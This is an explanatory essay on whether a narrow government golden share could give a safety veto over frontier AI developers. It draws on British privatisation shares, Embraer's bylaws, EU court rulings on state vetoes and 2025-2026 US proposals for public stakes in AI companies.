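# Could a Narrow Government Golden Share Give a Safety Veto over AI Developers Without Political Control?

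## What a golden share is and why it is proposed for AI developers

A golden share is a special share that lets its holder, usually a government, block specified company decisions regardless of how many ordinary shares it owns. The term dates from Britain in the 1980s, when the government sold state-owned companies and kept a golden share in some of them, often so it could block unwelcome takeovers. Other European countries, Russia and Brazil adopted versions of it, and in June 2025 the United States government obtained one in U.S. Steel as part of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel.

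In 2026 American politicians and AI companies began to argue seriously about whether the state should own part of the AI industry. A golden share is appealing because it seems to offer some public control without public ownership. A government that held one in a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability) might stop the release of a dangerous model while leaving prices, hiring and research to the company. This power would be a safety veto, meaning that the government could block a listed decision on defined safety grounds but could not order the company to do anything. The worry is that a government that can hold up a company's most valuable product can also demand things unrelated to safety.

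### How one share can carry a veto

A company's charter is its founding document, which American lawyers call the certificate of incorporation and British lawyers the articles of association. It sets out the classes of shares and the rights attached to each. Shareholders elect a board of directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter. The board hires the chief executive and supervises the business. Managers make the remaining decisions. At a frontier developer, these include most decisions that bear on safety, such as when to begin training a model, which tests to run on it, and when to release it, and shareholders do not ordinarily vote on them.

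In the simplest company each share carries one vote, so whoever buys most of the shares controls the board. A charter can separate control from ownership. Silicon Valley founders often hold a class of shares with extra votes. *Of Golden Shares and Godwin's Law* (Jackson, 2026) observes that these shares secure the founders' authority no matter how much equity their companies raise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a more elaborate arrangement. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when the company went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 percent of the voting power on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust charged with protecting the company's mission can appoint a majority of the directors. An outside investor can therefore hold a large stake in Anthropic with very little control over it.

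A golden share is an extreme case of this separation of votes from money. The charter creates a class that contains a single share, typically with a token face value and no claim on profits, and forbids the company to take certain decisions unless the share's holder consents. Those are the reserved decisions, and the person or body that may use the share is the veto holder. Suppose a company has a billion ordinary shares and all their owners vote to sell a subsidiary. The veto holder can still block the sale if it is a reserved decision, but has no say otherwise. A careful drafter also reserves any change to the clause that creates the golden share, since otherwise the ordinary shareholders could vote the veto out of the charter.

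Governments have mostly used golden shares to control takeovers and sales of major assets, which are rare, public and easy to identify. A model release is a management decision that a developer may make several times a year, based on test results that outsiders may never see. A charter that required the government's consent for each release would therefore involve it much more in running the company than the usual veto over takeovers does.

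### Golden shares, stakes, seats and licences

Public debate uses the term "golden share" loosely, grouping together holdings that let a government do different things. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, an essay from an American free-market think tank, applies the name to partial equity stakes in general. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* treats the U.S. Steel share as the first of the Trump administration's equity positions in more than a dozen companies. On the left, LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* quotes a list of "U.S. stakes" that includes the same share along with Bitcoin and TikTok.

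A passive equity stake is a holding of ordinary shares whose owner receives dividends and benefits from any rise in the share price, but takes no part in running the company. A board seat gives its holder access to confidential papers and a vote on everything that comes before the board. But the holder has only one vote among several and normally owes loyalty to the company, even if appointed by a government. A licence is permission to carry on an activity, which a regulator grants under a statute and can take away. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a licensing system for AI in which the regulator could withdraw a developer's licence, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. A licensing law applies to every company within its terms, willing or not, whereas a golden share binds only the company whose charter contains it.

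| Instrument | Source of the power | Share of profits | Can the holder stop a model release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share | A clause in the charter | Typically none | Yes, if release is a reserved decision |
| Passive equity stake | Ownership of ordinary shares | Yes | No |
| Board seat | Election by shareholders, or a right of appointment in the charter | None | Only with the votes of other directors |
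| Licence | A statute | None | Yes, if the statute makes release depend on the licence |

Real arrangements can combine several of these. For example, Chinese state bodies have bought stakes of about 1 percent in internet companies or their subsidiaries and received outsized powers with those stakes.

These differences matter when choosing precedents. R Street supports its warning with Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault, companies in which governments owned substantial equity. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent. With the help of a law that doubled the votes of long-term shareholders, it then blocked a resolution that the board wanted. A golden share would not have required that spending, but it would have given the state no say over the resolution unless voting rights were among the reserved decisions. The episode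 is good evidence that governments use the votes they have, but weaker evidence about a veto over a short list of decisions. The essay also argues that the usual checks fail when the same government is both shareholder and regulator, and this does apply to golden shares. A company that needs the government's goodwill elsewhere may give way on decisions the veto doesn't cover.

### The American proposals of 2025 and 2026

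The current debate began in August 2025, when the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. The grants came from the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes American semiconductor production. The stake is passive and came with no board seats, according to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*. When reporters asked President Trump on June 5, 2026 whether the government might also take stakes in AI companies, he cited the Intel stake as a success. He described an idea that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public," according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He argued that Americans would share in the wealth and like AI better as a result, but he did not mention safety or a veto. Industry supporters of the idea had discussed stakes between 1 and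 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed ten times as much in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of every share class, regardless of the company's charter. A company with 100 million shares in a class would have to issue another 100 million. At Anthropic, if the new shares carried the same votes as the old, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 50.1 percent to about 25 percent.

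A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and put as many directors on each board as those votes allowed. The President would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders submit, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Public safety is one of the commission's five goals, along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could pursue all five even against the company's financial interests. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the commission would use its votes to "block decisions" that hurt Americans and also to "push for policies" that help them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to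 become law while Republicans control Congress.

Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, and a new public wealth vehicle would hold it without paying cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The talks were "very preliminary," according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and OpenAI hoped that other AI companies would hand over similar stakes. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. The timing was awkward because the government had just delayed one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's chief executive,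 Sam Altman, presents the offer as a way to give Americans a share of AI's gains. A discussion in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised less generous possible motives, including government contracts and friendship with the President.

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Wu (2026) asks which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. The Intel stake gives the public a share of the gains but no seat on the board. OpenAI's offer would do much the same, because a 5 percent stake, even with ordinary voting rights, cannot block anything alone. Sanders's bill aims at both redistribution and oversight. A golden share with no claim on profits could serve only oversight.

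There is a case for keeping the two aims apart. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that share ownership is a poor way to make companies act in the public interest and tends to give them influence over the government. Its main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has not steered them toward greener policies, and whose dependence on those companies has inhibited government action on the climate. One country's experience with oil does not settle the matter for AI, but the objection is to the government having a financial interest in the companies, so it largely does not apply to a share that pays nothing.

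Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal for a golden share restricted to safety at AI companies. The closest is a City AM opinion article, *The UK government needs equity stakes in AI firms*, which calls for state stakes to protect citizens from the harms of AI and cites Britain's surviving golden shares in support. It calls for equity and a say in company decisions, which is broader than a veto over specified decisions. The narrow version has to be pieced together from golden shares in other industries.

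The American government already stops model releases without owning any share, which raises the question of why a government would want a golden share. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." If that is right, officials have plenty of power but too few rules for using it. The best argument for a golden share would then be that it forces someone to write those rules down.

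### Blocking, directing and three tests

A safety veto sounds compatible with private ownership because it lets the government block one option without directing what the company does instead. If the government vetoes a model's release, the developer can still choose whether to add safeguards and try again, offer the model to fewer customers, or shelve it and build something else.

A veto holder can demand conditions in exchange for its consent. Delay loses a developer money and perhaps its lead over competitors, so the company will often prefer to accept a condition, and the condition can concern anything. Some conditions serve the purpose of a safety veto, such as stronger protection against misuse by hackers. Others, such as where to build a data center or how a model should answer questions about politicians, would amount to government direction without a formal order. When the bargaining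 is private, outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of condition was set. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, July 2026) reports on one such negotiation. If officials required those changes in exchange for their approval, they were already using a power to block to steer the company, for better or worse.

A veto can become an order without any bargaining when a company proposes to stop doing something, because blocking the proposal compels the company to continue. R Street notes that the Trump administration invoked its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. A safety veto could avoid most of this problem by covering only decisions to start or release something. That limit is awkward, though, because a government might reasonably want to block a plan to drop a safeguard, which would compel the company to keep it.

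Any golden share in a frontier developer therefore has to pass three tests. The first, specification, is whether lawyers can describe the reserved decisions and the safety grounds precisely enough that the company, the veto holder and a judge would agree in advance on what the veto covers. For example, it is unclear whether "release of a model" includes giving the model to ten business customers, or letting the developer's own staff use it for months without selling it to anyone.

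A veto holder must learn of a decision in time and be able to enforce a refusal. The legal right to refuse can achieve little by itself. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the directors who had removed him left. A government can withstand pressure longer than a nonprofit board, but it would face the same investors and customers, as well as any officials who wanted the model released.

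The remaining test is purpose, or whether the veto is used only for safety. Using a power for ends other than those it was granted for is called mission creep. This test is in tension with the other two. A long list of reserved decisions and a loose definition of danger give an official with some other aim more chances to use the veto. Shortening the list and tightening the grounds reduces that risk, but it also makes it easier for a developer to evade the veto by arranging its affairs so that the decision that matters is never on the list.

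## What governments reserved in the UK privatisations and at Embraer

British ministers who sold state-owned companies in the 1980s and 1990s usually reserved only a few decisions for the government. By 1998 they had issued 51 golden shares, which officials called special shares, according to a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1998). Most of these protected a company's ownership and gave ministers no formal say in how managers ran the business. Brazil reserved more decisions at the aircraft maker Embraer, covering military work as well as ownership. Britoil, Jaguar and Embraer all had golden shares when they later received takeover bids, and in each case the government let the buyer proceed.

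### The standard British terms

A Treasury minister described the usual terms in Hansard (1996). Under the company's articles, no person or group acting together could hold more than 15 percent of the shares, and the board could cancel the votes on any excess. Removing that limit required both a shareholder resolution and the written consent of the minister who held the special share. The government could redeem the special share at any time, handing it back to the company for its face value, usually £1. The special share carried no vote at general meetings.

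These terms blocked takeovers by default. A bidder could buy 15 percent of the company, but to take control it had to persuade the other shareholders to delete the cap, which at Jaguar took a 75 percent majority, and then get the minister's consent. Ministers therefore did not need to detect a bid or rush to stop one. A veto over model releases would be harder to enforce this way, because a board can cancel the votes on a large shareholding after someone has bought it, but no charter clause can retrieve a model once outsiders have downloaded it.

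Some special shares, mainly at defence companies, also covered the nationality of directors, the sale of important assets and the total level of foreign ownership. At BAA, the airports company, major management decisions also needed the government's approval, according to *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a report by the consultancy Oxera for the European Commission. The government gave up that share in 2003 after the European Court of Justice ruled against it.

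Ministers gave some shares an end date and left others open-ended. The temporary ones were meant to give newly private companies time to settle. Jaguar's share, issued in August 1984, would lapse at the end of 1990. A minister said it protected the carmaker in its "formative years" (Hansard, 1986). The shares in the regional electricity and water companies lasted five years. Of the 20 shares that remained in 1998, 17 had no time limit. Two others, at the naval dockyards of Rosyth and Devonport, would last until nuclear work there was complete, so their duration depended on the hazard.

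An open-ended share could still end. Hansard (1995) lists no expiry date for the share in BT, the telephone company, but Hansard (2000) includes BT among the shares that had expired or been redeemed. An open-ended share lasts until a minister decides to give it up, whereas the government has to act to keep a temporary one beyond its expiry date.

### Britoil, 1988

Britoil was a Glasgow company that explored for and produced oil in the North Sea. When the government privatised it in 1982, it kept a special share that let it remove every director and appoint replacements. The share did not stop anyone from buying ordinary shares, but Nigel Lawson, then the energy secretary, called the government's powers over the board "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government considered unacceptable.

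BP bid for Britoil anyway. In January 1988 Lawson, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told MPs of the golden share that "in the present circumstances we will use it" (Hansard 1988). Thatcher said much the same in a letter to the Labour leader, Neil Kinnock (Thatcher 1988). By February 1 BP had agreed to buy a 24 percent stake from the American oil company Arco, which would raise BP's holding to almost 54 percent. Lawson now stressed the word "unacceptable" and told MPs that whether BP's control was acceptable would depend on talks with the company (Hansard 1988). Three days later the government declined to refer the takeover to the competition authority (Hansard 1988).

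Lawson announced a settlement on February 23, in a statement printed in Hansard (1988). BP agreed to increase spending on North Sea exploration from about £200 million a year to at least £300 million by 1990. It would manage its British oil fields from Glasgow, move at least 50 senior executives and technical staff to Scotland, and ensure that the takeover did not shrink the combined workforce in Glasgow and Aberdeen. The government would also have a say in choosing Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors. In return, the government would not use its special share as long as BP kept these commitments.

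MPs disagreed about what the share was for, and so about how well it had worked. Labour's John Smith quoted a minister's promise, in a 1982 speech, of "effective safeguards for Britoil's independence." By that standard, the share had failed completely. Some Conservatives replied that the aim had been to keep foreigners out, and that BP was British. Lawson, quoting the same speech, argued that he had promised only to prevent an unacceptable change of control, and that the share had enabled him to win valuable commitments.

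Lawson's defence is the most troubling for a narrow veto. The share gave the government power over who controlled Britoil, and he used it to negotiate about drilling budgets, office locations and jobs without having to exercise the veto. The bargain was more open than a private negotiation, however, because Lawson put BP's 32-paragraph letter in the House of Commons Library, where MPs could read what the company had promised and check whether it delivered.

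In July 1990 the energy minister, Peter Morrison, announced that the government would redeem its golden share in Britoil. In a statement printed in Hansard (1990), he said BP had raised the estimated reserves of Britoil's producing fields by 24.5 percent, after promising 5 percent, and had added about 500 jobs. Labour's Frank Dobson replied that the Commons Energy Committee doubted BP had kept to the spirit of its promise on jobs and wanted the government to keep the share for the time being. The government's reply to the committee was much less critical of BP, according to McGregor in the Glasgow newspaper the Herald.

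Even the drilling figures were disputed. BP counted 87 wells in its plans for 1990, but it would operate only 39 of them, with partners or other companies operating the rest. Dobson objected that BP was counting wells on acreage it had sold. Morrison said he had assurances that the wells would be drilled whoever owned the acreage. He also told Dobson that ministers could not use the share to intervene in the running of Britoil. That may have been true of the share's written terms, but he had just finished checking the promises about how BP ran Britoil.

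### Jaguar, 1989

Jaguar's special share followed the standard pattern, with a 15 percent cap that the minister could agree to lift. By autumn 1989, Ford and General Motors were building stakes in the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*. On October 31, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told MPs that he would consent to removing the cap if 75 percent of the shareholders' votes supported it. According to Hansard's *Jaguar plc*, Jaguar's chairman had learned of this at 11:45 that morning, less than four hours before Parliament did.

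Ridley's reason was that bidders, managers and shareholders were all having to guess how he would use his power, which was distorting their decisions (Hansard, 1989). Any veto without published criteria creates this uncertainty for companies, even if the holder never refuses anything. A frontier developer planning a release would face the same guesswork, with less time to wait for an answer.

Labour's Bryan Gould asked why Ridley had not first used the share to extract promises from the bidders, as Lawson had done with BP. Ridley said that this would be neither right nor possible, because the board and the shareholders should decide Jaguar's future and a bidder who disliked his conditions could wait fourteen months for the share to expire. The same government had used one golden share to bargain over jobs and investment, then refused to do so with another less than two years later.

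The end date probably explains part of the difference. If a veto will soon lapse, its holder can demand only what the buyer would concede to avoid waiting, which is less as the date approaches. Lawson, by contrast, could keep the Britoil share until BP had satisfied him. But Ridley also objected in principle to interfering with the companies' plans, and a minister with other views might have tried to get something in return for giving up the veto fourteen months early. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from the deadline and how much from the ministers' views.

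Ford agreed to buy Jaguar for $2.38 billion in November. General Motors declined to compete and said publicly that Ford's price "could not be justified," according to Honest John's *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989), a reprint of a New York Times report.

### What happened when the electricity caps expired

In December 1990 the government floated the twelve regional companies that distributed and supplied electricity in England and Wales. Each had a 15 percent ownership cap backed by a special share, and all twelve special shares ended on March 31, 1995. Oxera found that buyers took over all but one of the companies within about two years of that date. Four changed hands before the end of 1995, and the eleventh takeover, of Yorkshire Electricity, closed on April 1, 1997. American companies led seven of the eleven purchases. The remaining company, Southern Electric, merged with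 a Scottish rival in 1998.

Share prices did not react on the day the golden shares expired, because investors had known the date from the start. They reacted earlier, on December 14, 1994, when the conglomerate Trafalgar House said it was considering a bid for Northern Electric. Northern's shares rose about 10 percent more than the market that day, and those of the other eleven companies rose 6.6 percent more on average. The next day the government announced that it would not end the golden shares early, and Northern's price dipped. These price movements and the rush of takeovers are strong evidence that the caps had been keeping buyers out.

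In the water industry, by comparison, the government gave up its special shares in nine of the ten regional water and sewerage companies on January 1, 1995, and its powers over the tenth ended in 1996. Buyers completed only two takeovers of these companies in the two years after January 1995. Analysts at the time pointed to the water companies' weaker cash flow and heavy investment needs. Takeovers depended on buyers' interest as well as on removing the cap.

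The government kept some influence over the electricity companies after its golden shares expired. In April 1996 it blocked National Power's bid for Southern Electric over competition concerns, and it blocked Powergen's bid for Midlands Electricity the same day. The electricity regulator also kept its control over prices. When the regulator said in March 1995 that he was considering tighter limits, the companies' shares fell an average of 16 percent relative to the market in one day. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, argues that Britain could give up its golden shares in water and electricity because regulators already supervised those industries effectively. The British record therefore supports putting an end date on a veto when another body can take over the job, but it is weaker support for letting an AI safety veto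 lapse when no other body can.

All of this concerns ownership caps. Oxera treats vetoes over management decisions separately, because the harm they do depends on how well officials use them. The evidence of harm is mixed. Oxera compared six companies that had special rights with similar companies elsewhere, and four tended to perform worse, particularly in their operations. BAA was one of the two that did better, even though the government had to approve its major management decisions. But many of the airports it was compared with were partly state-owned, so its result is hard to interpret. Oxera also cites a study of 99 companies by Boardman and Laurin, who found that golden shares reduced long-term share-price performance.

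### The shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems

The British government still holds special shares in two of the country's most important defence companies. Under its *Articles of Association* of May 2022, Rolls-Royce needs the government's written consent to sell a material part of the group or of the business that makes nuclear propulsion units for submarines. It also needs consent to wind itself up voluntarily or to change certain articles, including one that requires British citizens on board committees.

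Rolls-Royce's articles treat a part of the business as material if it represents at least 25 percent of net assets or of average profits over three years, or if its sale price reaches 25 percent of net assets. The figures come from published, audited accounts. The company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a sale into smaller ones, because the articles add connected transactions together. The board must also use its powers to make subsidiaries comply, although companies within the group may sell assets to one another freely.

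Most of these rules require prior consent, so the company must wait for approval before it acts. Changes to the definitions in the articles are subject only to later objection. Rolls-Royce notifies the government, which has 20 business days to say whether the change would damage its rights and must judge this reasonably and in good faith. If the government does not reply, the company may go ahead.

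The BAE Systems share is narrower. Under the company's *Articles of Association* (2025), it needs the government's consent only to change particular articles, chiefly those on foreign shareholdings and the citizenship of directors. The government cannot use the share to block the sale of a factory or a weapons program. The directors can modify the protected rules with the government's approval, but even then they cannot set the limit on a foreign holder below 15 percent of the votes.

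That flexibility has a precedent. British Aerospace (now BAE) asked the government in 1985 to raise the limit on foreign ownership. According to Hansard (1989), Ridley agreed to raise it in August 1989, for Rolls-Royce as well, after reaching a deal with the European Commission. A four-year wait is tolerable for a rule about who may own shares, but it would be useless for an AI developer whose product may be obsolete within months.

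### Embraer's list

Brazil privatised Embraer in 1994 and kept a golden share, which is now one of about 740 million shares in the company. Under Embraer's *By-Laws*, the federal government can veto:

- a change in the company's name or corporate purpose
- a change in its logo, or the use of the logo
- the creation of military programs or changes to them, whether or not they involve Brazil
- the training of third parties in technology for military programs
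- an end to the supply of spare parts for military aircraft
- a transfer of control of the company
- changes to the golden share's rights and to certain other bylaws, including the limits on voting

A public takeover offer for Embraer also needs the government's prior approval. In addition, no shareholder may cast more than 5 percent of the votes, however many shares it owns. Foreign shareholders together may cast at most two-thirds as many votes as the Brazilian shareholders at a meeting, so if the Brazilians cast 60 votes, the foreigners can cast 40. Embraer says that keeping decisions in Brazilian hands was a condition of the privatisation.

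The board votes first on any decision on the list. If it approves, its chairman notifies the director the government elected, and the company notifies the economy ministry. The government then has 30 days to object, and silence counts as approval. If the government objects, the board must reconsider. Where the law also requires a shareholder vote, the government can use its veto again at that meeting. The government's director will normally have seen the proposal before the 30 days begin.

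### The Boeing deal, 2018 to 2020

In January 2018 Boeing, which wanted to buy into Embraer, offered to keep the golden share in place, but a Brazilian official said the government had turned down the proposal because Boeing would take control of the company (Edwards, 2018, *Boeing Amenable to Keeping Brazil's Golden Share in Embraer to Advance Tie-Up*). Officials worried that Washington would have the final say over Brazilian defence programs and technology (Oman Observer, *Boeing willing to preserve Brazil's 'golden share' in Embraer deal*). They may well have doubted that a veto over the listed decisions could protect Brazil's interests once an American company was making all the others.

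The companies then restructured the deal. In July 2018 they signed a memorandum of understanding under which Embraer would move its commercial aircraft business into a new company owned 80 percent by Boeing and 20 percent by Embraer. Embraer would remain a separate company and keep its defence business, and the two companies would also set up a joint venture in defence. They announced the approved terms in December.

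On January 10, 2019, the government decided not to use its veto, according to ANBA's *Brazilian government clears Embraer-Boeing deal* (2019). President Jair Bolsonaro had met that day with the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and science and officials from the economy ministry and the three armed services. The presidency's statement, quoted by Brasil de Fato, said that the final proposal preserved Brazil's sovereignty and national interests. Two weeks later Embraer (2019) called a shareholder meeting for February 26, and the shareholders approved the sale. Boeing terminated the agreement in April 2020, saying that Embraer had not met its conditions, which Embraer disputed. The golden share did not cause the deal to fail, since the government had cleared it fifteen months earlier.

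The list covers more than defence. Three of its seven items concern military work, but the item on control applies to the whole company, including passenger jets. The final deal may not have fallen under that item, though. Both the current bylaws and the 2011 bylaws that Embraer filed in the United States refer to control of Embraer itself. Boeing was buying most of a new company, and Embraer's shareholders would have kept their shares in Embraer. On a strict reading, the government could arguably have vetoed only the parts of the deal that touched military programs or another item on the list. But the government reviewed the entire sale and judged it against the national interest, a standard that is not on the list.

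The golden share would also not have covered the commercial business after the deal, since the new company would have had its own bylaws. As a minority shareholder, Embraer would have had some vetoes there, including over moving existing operations out of Brazil, according to BloombergQuint's *Embraer to Have Limited Blocking Power in Boeing Joint Venture*. But it could not have vetoed the amount or timing of funding that Boeing considered, in good faith, to serve a legitimate business purpose. An AI developer could try to avoid a golden share in a similar way, by moving its models into a new company. The Rolls-Royce rules on subsidiaries and asset sales are a better starting point for preventing this than Embraer's list.

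### Visible acts and unstated reasons

The British and Brazilian lists mostly name corporate acts that leave a record. A share register shows whether someone holds 15 percent of a company, and audited accounts show whether a sale exceeds 25 percent of its assets. A judge can decide whether a company sold a business or changed its name without assessing whether doing so was dangerous. Disputes about these shares have therefore rarely been about whether a decision was on the list.

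Embraer's list is drafted more loosely. It lets the government veto changes to military programs, but the bylaws do not say how large a change must be, and engineers change a program whenever they revise a design. The item on the logo, read literally, would require government approval each time the company printed its logo on a brochure. Of the items on the list, the one on military programs is closest to the everyday technical decisions that a safety veto would have to cover.

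The lists do not state the grounds for refusing consent. When an MP asked in 1995 when the government would use its special shares, the minister replied that it was "not possible to define in advance the circumstances." Leaving the grounds undefined allowed Lawson to bargain over drilling and Ridley to let Jaguar be taken over. A safety veto would need defined grounds. The release of a model can be as easy to observe as the sale of a subsidiary, but whether the model is too dangerous to release is a judgement about risk, and neither the British articles nor Embraer's bylaws offer any wording for it.

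## The conditions EU judges set for a lawful state veto

EU judges put limits on open-ended vetoes of the kind that Britain and Brazil had kept. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, sued a series of member states over the special rights they had kept in privatised companies. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had to decide when a state may hold a veto over a private company, and it ruled against most of the vetoes. The judges often accepted the government's aim but objected to how much discretion the minister had in pursuing it, so the rulings are a useful guide for anyone drafting a safety veto.

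### Why an unused veto can break EU law

The lawsuits rested on the free movement of capital, a basic rule of the EU's single market. The EU treaty bans restrictions on capital movements, which include share purchases, both between member states and between member states and the rest of the world. Golden shares mostly affect what EU law calls direct investors, who want a real part in managing or controlling the company, rather than portfolio investors, who only want a financial return.

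France held a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and argued that it treated French and foreign investors alike. In *Commission v France* (2002), the European Court of Justice rejected this defence because the treaty bans more than unequal treatment. The judges asked only whether the rules were liable to deter investors. A veto can keep capital out of France even if the minister never uses it. If a minister can stop a Dutch company from buying a third of a French one, or from later selling a subsidiary, the shares are worth less to the Dutch company and it may never make an offer.

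According to the European Court of Justice in *Commission v Belgium* (2002), Belgium told the Commission that it had never used its special rights in two gas companies and promised not to use them against investors from other member states. The Commission sued anyway, and Belgium accepted in principle that its rules fell under the treaty. The Commission also did not have to prove that the rules had deterred any investor. In a later case, Germany pointed out that Volkswagen's shares were among the most heavily traded in Europe, and the judges replied that the case concerned direct investors, not portfolio investors.

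The rush of takeovers after Britain's electricity caps expired suggests that the judges were right that limits on ownership deter investors. There is less evidence that vetoes over management decisions do so, but EU law treats them the same way. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2003), a case about the British airports company BAA, the European Court of Justice held that requiring state approval for certain company decisions also restricts the movement of capital, because it limits how far shareholders can take part in running the business. A veto over model releases would almost certainly count as a restriction for the same reason.

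### The test a government has to pass

A restriction can still be lawful if the government justifies it. The main requirement is proportionality, which means that a restriction must suit a legitimate aim and go no further than the aim needs. Across the golden share cases, the judges asked for six things:

1. The veto must serve a legitimate public interest. A government that relies on public security has to point to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, and it cannot decide alone what qualifies.
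2. It must not discriminate between domestic investors and those from other EU countries. The Commission's 1997 guidance allowed discriminatory rules only under the treaty's own exceptions, such as public security.
3. It must be suitable, meaning that using the veto would actually help to achieve the aim.
4. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would do the job.
5. The company and its investors must be able to find out in advance, from precise and objective criteria, when the government will refuse.
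6. Anyone the veto affects must be able to challenge it in court.

Spain's golden share law shows how a veto can meet one of these conditions and fail another. It required official approval before certain privatised companies could merge, break up, dissolve or sell particular assets. According to the European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), the tobacco company Tabacalera and the bank Argentaria did not provide public services, so Spain had no legitimate interest to protect there. The judges accepted that Spain could protect the supply of oil, electricity and telephone services in a crisis, but the law still failed for the companies that provided them because officials had very broad discretion and investors could not tell when they would refuse approval.

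Spain allowed companies to challenge a refusal in court, but its law gave judges no precise criteria for reviewing one, so the right of appeal offered little protection. A safety veto that promised an appeal without defining danger would have the same defect. Spain's arrangement was also due to last only ten years, but this did not help its case. A sunset clause limits how long a government can misuse a veto, but under EU law it does not make an unlawful veto lawful.

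### Belgium's pipelines and France's oil company

On June 4, 2002, the same panel of judges upheld Belgium's golden shares and struck down France's. The judges accepted both governments' stated aim of protecting energy supplies in a crisis, but they ruled differently because of how each government had designed its veto.

Belgium held one golden share in SNTC, a pipeline company, and another in Distrigaz, a gas distributor. Each company had to notify the energy minister before it sold its strategic assets or pledged them as security for a loan. For SNTC's pipelines, the rule also covered a change of use. The minister then had 21 days to object if he considered the transaction would harm the national interest in energy.

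A separate procedure covered board decisions. The minister appointed two representatives, who attended board meetings but could not vote. If they thought a decision conflicted with the country's energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight working days. The four days ran from the meeting if the company had properly invited the representatives. Otherwise they ran from the day the representatives found out about the decision, so a company could not use up the time by keeping them away.

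France's decree required anyone who wanted to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of Elf-Aquitaine to get the economy minister's approval at each threshold. The government could also oppose the sale of Elf's majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including its companies in Gabon and Congo, or their use as collateral. The decree's only stated purpose was to protect "the national interest."

| | Belgium: lawful | France: unlawful |
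|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Sale, pledging or change of use of pipelines and other strategic assets; board decisions that conflict with energy policy | Shareholdings above three thresholds; sale or pledging of stakes in four subsidiaries |
| Form of the veto | Later objection | Prior consent for shareholdings, later objection for the subsidiaries |
| Deadline for the minister | 21 days for assets; eight working days for board decisions | The judges mentioned none |
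| Grounds | Harm to the national interest in energy, or conflict with energy policy | The national interest |
| Written reasons | Yes | The judges mentioned no such duty |
| Appeal | To Belgium's highest administrative court, which could suspend or annul the veto | The judges did not discuss one |

The European Court of Justice gave three main reasons for accepting the Belgian system. The system left companies free to make their own decisions unless the minister stepped in within strict time limits. It covered only strategic assets and particular management decisions about them. The minister could step in only when energy policy was under threat, and he had to give written reasons that a court could review. In France, by contrast, the court said investors had "no indication whatever" of the circumstances in which the minister would approve or refuse a purchase.

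The two grounds are closer in wording than the results suggest. "The national interest in the energy sector" is hardly precise, and the Commission argued that Belgium's criteria were too vague as well. The judges seem to have tolerated a fairly general ground because so much else was tightly defined, including the list of assets, the deadlines and the review. This is encouraging for a safety veto, since nobody can write an exact definition of a dangerous model. But a drafter should be careful about relying on that tolerance, and a charter should state the duty to give reasons outright. In the Belgian case, that duty was not in the articles of the decrees that the judges quoted. Belgium's lawyers described it in their pleadings and at the hearing, and the Commission did not contradict them.

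While the dispute was under way, France proposed a narrower decree. The draft, from February 1999, would have required approval only where a shareholding "might threaten to disrupt" the country's oil supplies. The Commission thought the change inadequate, and the judges ruled on the original decree, so they never decided whether the narrower wording would have been lawful. Two months after the draft, French officials told the Commission that they also wanted Elf's decision-making to stay in France and feared a takeover by a company from outside the EU. Their security argument was that France could requisition Elf's foreign crude oil in a crisis only if the head office remained in France. Still, a general reference to the national interest would have let a minister block a buyer either for security or just to keep Elf's decision-making in France, and outsiders could not have known which reason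 mattered.

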